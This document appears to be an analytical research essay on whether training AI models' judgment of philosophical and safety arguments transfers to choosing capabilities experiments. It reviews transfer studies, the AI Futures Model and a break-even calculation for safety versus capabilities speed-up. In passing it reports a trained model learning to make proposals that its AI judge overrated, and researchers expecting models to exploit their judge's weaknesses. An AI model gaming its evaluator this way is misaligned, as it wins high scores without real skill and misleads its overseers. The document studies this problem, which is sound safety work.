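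Training a judge may also improve the ideas a model proposes. When Qwen3-30B trained against the citation judge, a panel of three AI models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5 percent of the time. The rate was still 73 percent when the judge had no citation training, so most of the improvement over an even split didn't depend on what the judge had learned from citations. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the ideas may only have looked better.

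Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journal prestige instead of citations and found much weaker transfer. They reduced each article to its research question and theoretical framing, and trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published it. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. After training on about 4,500 management articles, GPT-4.1 reached 55.0 percent in management but averaged only 37.9 percent across seven other social sciences. Qwen3-4B reached 59.2 percent in management and 32.4 percent elsewhere.

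Counting only what each model scored above chance, the ratios are:

GPT-4.1: (37.9 − 25) ÷ (55.0 − 25) = 0.43

Qwen3-4B: (32.4 − 25) ÷ (59.2 − 25) = 0.22

Even these figures may overstate transfer, because some of the gain in other fields could come from learning to use all four labels. Six of the eleven leading models that Gong and colleagues tested never put any article in the lowest tier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no special training, averaged 34.3 percent across the eight fields, which is higher than the management-trained Qwen3-4B scored outside its own field.

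Training on the field being judged worked much better than training on management. Copies of Qwen3-4B, each trained on one of the seven other fields, averaged 58.1 percent, and each took about an hour to train on a single chip. A developer with a few thousand examples from the field it cares about would have little use for a judge trained on management.

Some of the difference from the citation results may come from the tasks. A model can choose between two papers in the same subfield by looking for the broader or more useful idea, and that may work in most sciences. To name a journal's tier, it has to know how demanding the field's best journals are. Choosing experiments usually means comparing options within one field, so it is closer to the citation task in this respect. In both experiments, though, the larger models generally transferred more.

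### Training on philosophical arguments

The Redwood team's August 2026 experiment, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, comes closest to the training that people disagree about. The team fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on LMCA's expert-rated critiques of arguments. The model rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. Training raised the probability of digits near the expert's rating, so it penalized small errors less than large ones.

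The team divided the data into training and test critiques in five different ways and trained a copy of the model on each. All five copies became better at ranking critiques they hadn't seen, and they closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. On one of the divisions, the team reported the ranking error in both English and Mandarin, where lower is better:

| Test critiques | Before training | After 3 passes through the data | After 12 passes |
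|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Translated into Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer run halved the English error with only 262 training critiques, and it transferred better to Mandarin. The Mandarin improvement was 0.42 times the English one after three passes (0.0145 ÷ 0.0348) and 0.75 times after twelve (0.0433 ÷ 0.0574). On two of the other divisions, three passes made the model worse in Mandarin, and the team suspects they stopped training too early. Developers who test for transfer after a short run could therefore miss some of it.

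The gains also held when the team had the critiques paraphrased, so the model hadn't just memorised the wording of good and bad critiques. Both tests are still very close to the original task, because a translated or paraphrased critique makes the same point about the same argument.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting weak critiques. One test set had 58 AI-written critiques that the experts rated at 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained model scored 29 percent of them at 0.9 or higher, and the trained model scored none of them that high. The untrained model also overrated 10 percent of the equally bad critiques written by people, and training eliminated those errors too.

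Fluent, confident writing may have misled the untrained model. The selection of the AI-written critiques could also be responsible. The dataset's makers used AI judges to choose them, which favoured bad critiques that such judges tend to rate highly.

A model that learns to reject fluent nonsense would probably be better at screening AI-written research proposals in any field, including capabilities research. But a lab also has to choose between competent proposals, and learning to reject terrible critiques might not help much with that. The team didn't test the model on research proposals or experiments, or test whether it could write better arguments itself.

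Because one expert rated most of the critiques, the model could also have learned that expert's preferences. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, measured how specific such preferences can be. Two researchers with PhD-level training and three AI models each rated the same 2,000 research ideas, and the team trained a separate copy of Qwen3.8-27B on each set of ratings. They then checked how often each copy ranked pairs of ideas in the same order as each rater, where guessing gets about 50 percent:

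| Copy trained on the ratings of | Agreement with researcher 1 (%) | Agreement with researcher 2 (%) | Agreement with Claude Haiku 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6 | 74.6 | 71.7 |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4 | 45.8 | 91.7 |

The copies trained on one person's ratings predicted the other person's ratings nearly as well. The copy trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted Haiku's very well but did slightly worse than guessing on researcher 2's. For this pair of raters, getting much better at predicting the AI would not have made a model any better at predicting the person, even though both rated the same ideas. This matters because developers may be tempted to replace human ratings, which are expensive, with AI ratings.

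### Training on measured results

Expert ratings and citations are both opinions in a sense, so some researchers have instead trained models to predict which method worked better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads descriptions of two ideas from the same conference paper and predicts which one did better on most of the paper's tests. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it an AI agent that found and summarised earlier papers. On 1,585 new pairs, each including at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, accuracy rose from about 52 to 77 percent. As in the citation experiment, an answer counted as correct only if it was right with the two ideas presented in both orders.

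The same training helped the older GPT-3.5 Turbo much less, raising its accuracy from 45.0 to 53.7 percent. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and knows more recent research. At the time, they thought untrained models did no better than guessing at this task. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), other studies have since found that models choose the better of two ideas more often than chance.

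Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 pairs from areas they knew. Five experts judged each pair, spending over 45 minutes on it in total. Their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent for the AI system. The difference is only seven pairs, but the comparison favoured the experts, because only the AI system had to give the same answer with the pair in both orders. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact raised the human score to 60 percent.

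If people who work in a field can barely predict which of its methods will perform best, a philosopher's skill at judging arguments is unlikely to be enough to predict this. The model had practice on thousands of pairs of methods with known results, which the experts lacked. Philosophy can't provide this practice, and most safety research provides little of it.

Published papers are an imperfect test because researchers rarely publish ideas that fail. So Wen and colleagues also tried the system on 33 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, about half of them from an AI. Researchers had spent over 100 hours on average carrying out each one. The system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat an existing method in 21 of the 33 cases (63.6 percent). With so few cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47 to 80 percent.

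In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to judge research ideas in language processing and tested whether it also improved in other fields. The training data was about 10,600 pairs of methods from public leaderboards. On new pairs from language processing, the model's accuracy rose from 20.1 to 77.1 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without this training. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, its accuracy rose from 3.6 to 45.7 percent.

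These figures give a transfer ratio of 42.1 ÷ 57.0 = 0.74, which is very misleading because the untrained model scored only 3.6 percent in the other fields, where it nearly always contradicted itself when the ideas swapped places. The ratio falls to 20.7 ÷ 52.1 = 0.40 if gains are measured from 25 percent, the score for guessing at random in each order. Even that may be too high, because tossing a coin once per pair and keeping the same choice after the swap would score 50 percent, which the trained model didn't reach in the other fields.

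The test in the other fields was also harder, because it included many close contests that the main test had excluded. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 15 points there too, so harder questions explain part of the trained model's drop from 77.1 to 45.7 percent. These results are poor evidence either for or against transfer.

A better result comes from the test built by Wen and colleagues, which mixes language processing with computer vision, robotics and other parts of machine learning. The best of Mule and colleagues' models scored 67.5 percent on it, well above what always guessing the same answer could achieve. The models were trained only on language processing, though part of the test also covers that field.

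That model was trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It scored 71.4 percent on the test from its training field, slightly below the model that scored 77.1 percent. It beat that model by 3 points in the unfamiliar fields, which could be chance, and by 4 points on the larger mixed test, which probably isn't chance.

The results don't establish that learning to reason makes judgment more general, because the model's written reasoning got shorter during training and often became superficial. It sometimes chose an idea for being "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates. Newer methods do tend to beat older ones throughout machine learning, so a model could learn to recognise them and do better across many fields without becoming a better researcher. Recognising newer methods wouldn't help a laboratory choose between two ideas its staff had at the same time.

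### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a model on philosophical or safety judgment and then tests whether it chooses better capabilities experiments. A limited search found no other study that does. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* comes closest, but it trains a model on this kind of judgment and tests it only on rating critiques.

The study closest to the right kind of test trained a model directly on capabilities experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how small language models learn. Running every proposal would have cost millions of dollars, so they had GPT-6 Sol predict the results from records of real experiments and used its predictions as rewards. After training, they ran the model's proposals on set-ups it hadn't trained on.

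Before training, the average proposal for standard language models raised their prediction error by 7.9 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. After training, the average proposal lowered it by 17.1 thousandths. GPT-6 Sol's own proposals lowered it by only 6.2 thousandths, even with 300 experiment records to consult. The project cost about $56,000, including the training.

The skill also transferred to an unfamiliar family of models. In a separate run, Lin and colleagues left out every experiment on the Qwen3 family, then asked for proposals to improve a Qwen3 model. The average gain was 53.7 thousandths of a bit, compared with 3.5 before training and 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol with records. Wang and colleagues found something similar without changing any weights. When an AI system chose 24 experiments on one set-up, records from other set-ups improved its best result by 11.6 percent, which is 0.73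 times the 15.8 percent improvement from that set-up's own records.

Transfer within capabilities research therefore looks strong, which leaves less for judgment from philosophy to add.

Lin and colleagues also found that, as training continued, their model learned to make proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated, a problem that would be worse in philosophy. In a run where GPT-6 Sol had only the original 100 records, its accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72 to 37 percent, which is worse than guessing. It rated one harmful change to the Nanochat recipe highly, and the share of the trained model's Nanochat proposals that used this change rose from 30 to 79 percent. In the main run, the researchers regularly carried out the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the results to the records. GPT-6 Sol still ranked 61 percent of pairs correctly at the end of that run, and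 the share of Nanochat proposals with the harmful change fell to 8 percent.

A developer who trains a model to score well with a judge of philosophical arguments can't run an experiment to find out which arguments the judge overrates, and can only ask the experts for more ratings. The Redwood team already expects models to exploit the weaknesses of its judge. A model that learned to do this might get high scores without reasoning any better, and it would then have no better judgment to transfer to capabilities research.

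## How much transfer would make the training speed up capabilities more than it helps safety?

Training a model's judgment on safety proposals could also make it better at choosing capabilities experiments. The training could still be good for safety if this spillover is small enough. How small it must be depends on how much each kind of research speeds up when AIs' research taste improves. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate this in detail for capabilities research in its AI Futures Model, published in December 2025.

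### How taste enters the AI Futures Model

The model predicts when AI will automate AI research and how fast AI will improve after that. A company's experiment throughput, roughly how many experiments it can complete, depends on its computing power and its coding labour, both human and AI. The model multiplies this by taste:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

A company that doubles its taste gets as much from its experiments as if it had run twice as many. Extra coding labour helps much less, because the model assumes that coding labour has diminishing returns and that experiments still need chips. With typical settings and equal weight on computing and coding, doubling coding labour raises throughput by only about 19 percent.

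In the model, the median human researcher has a taste of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI taste rises on the same scale as effective compute grows, meaning the compute developers would need to train an equally good AI system with present-day methods. AI systems replace the researchers they outperform, and the company's taste is the average of whoever is left.

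Better taste leads to more efficient training, which raises effective compute and so improves AI taste again. But improvements also get harder to find. If computing power and coding stay fixed, the model reduces to:

growth rate of training efficiency ∝ (training efficiency)^(m − β)

Here m is the number of times AI taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If m is greater than β, better taste alone keeps progress accelerating. With β = 1 and m = 1.2, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(−0.2) = 0.87 times as long as the one before. With m = 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long, and progress slows down.

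Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, chose settings that give a 38 percent chance of this self-sustaining acceleration. Many of the other simulations still reach superintelligence quickly. The median simulation takes five years to go from full automation of coding to superintelligence.

Suppose training on safety problems makes a model's taste in capabilities research 10 percent better at every level of capability. If computing power stays fixed, each later level then takes 1 ÷ 1.1 = 91 percent as long to reach. But m doesn't change, so the training can't start a self-sustaining acceleration that wouldn't have happened anyway. It could only do that if it helped stronger models more than weaker ones, which is possible, since larger models generally showed more transfer in the experiments on judging papers.

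### Objections to the model

In the model, AI taste is the result of effective compute. A critic argued that researchers instead build taste from the experiments they see or read about, and that it becomes outdated as the field moves on to unfamiliar methods. If so, better taste can't drive progress alone for long, because a company needs a steady supply of new experiments to keep it current. Training in philosophy would also add less, since it supplies no experiments. This view fits the finding that records of past experiments improve an AI model's predictions more than longer reasoning does. Another commenter noted that AI coding lets people run more experiments, so human taste may be improving faster than it does in the model.

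Averaging also gives too little weight to the few outstanding researchers who can set the direction for a whole company. One of the model's makers replied that the team had meant to change the averaging but hadn't got to it in time. The model also leaves out the possibility that people and AI have complementary taste and choose better together than either would alone.

Nobody knows whether the scale works far above the human range. Taken literally, it implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good as the median researcher's. The model caps taste to limit such extrapolation. Even within the human range, the evidence for the scale is a survey of 12 people.

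The most serious objection to the model is that it failed to predict the speed-up of 2026. The December version predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its makers' previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more ways to predict when coding will be automated, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on revenue, but their forecasts barely changed.

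METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) greatly changed forecasts of how much AI speeds up AI development. METR, an independent research organisation, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

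Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure. In the median simulation, AI's research taste had already reached a median researcher's level by September 2026, and AI that could replace a company's whole research staff arrived in February 2027. Simulations that also matched a smaller speed-up in May gave later dates, and extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027. thezvi puts the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

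The model's developers haven't settled on an explanation for its error. The model is still useful for seeing how taste could affect progress, but its estimates of the size of the effect are rough.

### The break-even transfer ratio

The calculation below is this reference's own illustration, and its inputs are invented. Suppose training improves a model's taste in safety research by a fraction s, and its taste in capabilities research by the transfer ratio τ times s. A share a of safety output scales with AI taste, and so does a share b of capabilities output. The amount of safety work that gets done before AI reaches a given level of capability then changes by the factor:

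(1 + a·s) ÷ (1 + b·τ·s)

The numerator is the gain in safety output per month, and the denominator is the speedup in capabilities research, which leaves fewer months for safety work. The factor is above 1 only if τ is less than a/b, however large s is.

If safety taste improves by 20 percent (s = 0.2) and a = b = 0.4, safety research speeds up by 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 percent. If τ is 0.5, capabilities research speeds up by 4 percent, and the factor is 1.08 ÷ 1.04 = 1.038, a gain of about 4 percent. If τ is 1.5, capabilities research speeds up by 12 percent, and the factor is 1.08 ÷ 1.12 = 0.964, a loss of about 4 percent.

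| Transfer ratio τ | Change in safety research done in time | Change in work limited by calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | +3.8% | −3.8% |
| 1 | 0 | −7.4% |
| 1.5 | −3.6% | −10.7% |

The last column is for work that better AI taste can't speed up, such as passing legislation. For this work a is 0, so any positive τ leaves it with less time. If a campaign for a law would otherwise have 24 months before AI reached some dangerous level, a τ of 0.5 would cut that to 24 ÷ 1.04 = 23.1 months, a loss of about four weeks. With τ at 1.5, the campaign would lose about eleven weeks.

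Someone who cares about both kinds of work has to set the limit on τ lower. If a third of all valuable safety work depends on calendar time, the average a falls from 0.4 to 0.27, and the break-even ratio falls from 1 to 0.67. This calculation still treats the two kinds of work as interchangeable, but a few percent more research may not make up for an essential law missing its deadline by a month.

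The transfer ratios for judging papers can't simply replace τ, because they compare test scores, while τ compares improvements in research productivity.

Progress in capabilities can also improve taste, but this feedback doesn't by itself change the result. If the training improves taste by the same percentage at every level of capability, it shortens the time spent at each level by the same fraction. But companies also buy more chips every year. If research speeds up, they reach each level earlier, when they have fewer chips, so the training saves somewhat less time.

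### What affects the two shares

The AI Futures Model implies a high value of b once AI makes all the research decisions. In the model, taste multiplies all research effort, so 10 percent better taste makes training methods improve 10 percent faster. Larger training runs also make models more capable, but taste doesn't affect those gains. If half of the growth in capability came from larger runs, 10 percent better taste would speed up capabilities by about 5 percent, so b would be about 0.5. The value would be lower while people still made most of the research decisions.

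If training runs stopped growing and AI made every research decision, *b* would be 1. With *a* still at 0.4, the break-even ratio would fall to 0.4, so a τ of 0.5 would produce a loss of about 2 percent instead of a gain of about 4 percent.

A shortage of computing power makes research taste more valuable, so it may not keep b low. A company with too few chips can't test all the ideas its AI produces, which is a good reason to doubt that more coding labour, or more ideas of the same quality, would speed up research very much. But the shortage also makes it more important to pick the right ideas to test. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* explains that testing a change to the training process means training a new model, so researchers are constantly limited in how many experiments they can run. A company that can run only ten experiments needs to choose them more carefully than one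 that can run a thousand.

There is some doubt about how tight the limit is. A commenter on the AI Futures Model noted that Anthropic serves millions of users and might be able to move much more of its computing to research. The model's estimate of how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is also very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 2 to 201 times as fast.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which covers METR's investigation, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. The employees may have overestimated their productivity gains, or most of the extra work may have had little effect on progress. METR was confident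 that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. So a shortage of chips may weaken the effect of extra labour without putting a firm limit on progress.

Outsiders can't check this part of the investigation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would help most with estimating b.

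Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research expect that the work needed to make AI safe to defer to benefits more from thinking, relative to computing, than capabilities research does. As AI makes thinking abundant, this safety work should get easier to keep up with. This is an argument for a high value of a, as long as better judgment helps this work as much as extra thinking does.

Better research taste may be worth more in some parts of safety research than in others. Many safety experiments take few resources, so a team with plenty of AI labour can try most of its ideas and loses little by choosing badly. Conceptual safety work has few experiments to test its ideas, so it should benefit the most from better taste.

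Conceptual work is also the hardest to check. Greenblatt and Stastny warn that reviewing a project that would take people several years may take many months or years, because reviewers need almost as much context as the people who did the work. If people check everything before acting on it, *a* stays low however good the AI's judgment is, because they can use the work only as fast as they can review it.

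The two shares will probably rise at different times. Capabilities research has better metrics, so companies may trust AI to choose experiments before they trust it to plan safety research. Then b would be higher than a, and even modest transfer could do net harm. Training that becomes useful only after people hand conceptual safety work over to AI would have a better ratio, but it would have less time to help.

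### What companies will train anyway

The calculation so far assumes that nobody else would have improved the model's taste. But companies have strong reasons to train capabilities taste directly, and it is already improving quickly. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that taste as Jaffe and Sherburn's test measures it has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a 10 percent improvement is worth about 12 days:

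3 months × log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.41 months

If the improvement adds to whatever companies do themselves, capabilities taste stays about 12 days ahead of where it would have been. If companies would soon have found the same improvement anyway, the head start lasts only until then.

We can include this in the formula by counting only the part of each gain that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If companies' own training would have supplied three quarters of the gain in capabilities taste but only a quarter of the gain in safety taste, the break-even ratio is three times as high. With τ at 1.5, safety output rises by 6 percent and capabilities research speeds up by only 3 percent, so a loss of 4 percent becomes a gain of about 3 percent.

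The break-even ratio depends on the difference between the fractions of the two gains that companies would have supplied anyway. If companies would have supplied three quarters of both, the ratio is still 1, and the loss only shrinks from about 4 percent to 1 percent. So supporters of the training need to show both that companies will develop taste anyway and that they will neglect it in safety research.

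Lin and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that direct training is cheap and works. The evidence that companies will neglect safety taste is weaker, since it rests mainly on the argument that conceptual work brings in little money and is hard to score. Companies might also train conceptual judgment heavily if they found it helped their own research, which is most likely if τ is high.

A few days or weeks could still matter. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that AI systems with a good enough start would have more than a 90 percent chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate amount of lead time, such as a month. Twelve days is a large part of that. But they define lead time as the time before outside dangers arrive, including less careful developers. If only a careful developer's research speeds up, its lead grows, and it can spend the extra time on safety. If everyone speeds up,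 there is less time for any work that takes a fixed amount of calendar time.

### Ways to reduce the spillover

Choosing the right training topics could lower τ. A developer might train a model to find gaps in the argument that an AI system is safe, rather than to compare proposals for machine-learning experiments. This could be worthwhile even if it improved safety taste less. Suppose training on experiment proposals gives s = 0.2 and τ = 0.8, while training on safety arguments gives s = 0.1 and τ = 0.2. With both shares at 0.4, training on proposals increases the safety research done in time by 1.5 percent, and training on safety arguments increases it by 3.2 percent. Training on proposals also reduces calendar-limited work by 6 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for safety arguments.

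This approach assumes that what a model learns depends mostly on the topic. If the model mainly learns a habit, such as looking for other explanations, it may transfer that habit whatever the training topic was. Conceptual topics are also harder to score reliably.

A developer who tries many kinds of training, as Greenblatt and Stastny suggest, could also test each one's effect on experiment choice and drop the topics that improve it too much. That requires tests that can detect small changes in both experiment choice and safety judgment, and the existing test of safety judgment is too noisy.

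Developers can also restrict access to the training data. Expert judgments of safety research are slow and expensive to collect, so a company without them would need time to gather its own. But the Redwood team improved its judge with only 262 rated critiques, and a large company could easily pay experts for that many. Restricting the data would matter more if good training needed tens of thousands of examples.

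Restricting the data does little if the trained model is widely available, because outsiders can use it directly or train another model on its answers. A company that keeps both the data and the model to itself still has to stop its own capabilities researchers from using them. The restriction therefore depends on good security and on staff following an internal rule even when the model could help them beat competitors.

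Greenblatt and Stastny point out that unpublished conceptual research from two groups, MIRI and CLR, could also be used to test AI systems. A model can't have seen the findings in training, so a developer can check whether it reproduces or improves on them. Publishing the research would ruin it as a test, whether or not it also helped capabilities researchers.

Keeping elicitation methods private could matter more than protecting any one dataset, since companies could reuse a method even if τ is close to zero. But secrecy also keeps the method from other safety teams. Suppose a group that does a tenth of all safety research keeps its method private, so capabilities researchers gain nothing from it. With s = 0.2 and a = 0.4, total safety output rises by 0.8 percent. If the group published the method instead, and it helped everyone with an effective ratio of only 0.5, safety research would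 gain 3.8 percent despite the faster capabilities work. Secrecy is better if companies can use the method just as effectively as safety teams can.

Anthropic recently made a similar choice when it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. He also gave commercial sensitivity as a reason, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

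A company can have both safety and commercial reasons for keeping a method secret, and outsiders can't easily tell which matters more. Secrecy also doesn't slow the company's own capabilities work. A safety group without a capabilities team has a better case for keeping a method private, but it still has to decide which safety teams to trust with it, and many of those teams work inside AI companies.

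Lifland and colleagues think that if a US company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Keeping the method secret may then delay its spread by only a few months, and that delay is more useful if safety teams can use the method in the meantime.
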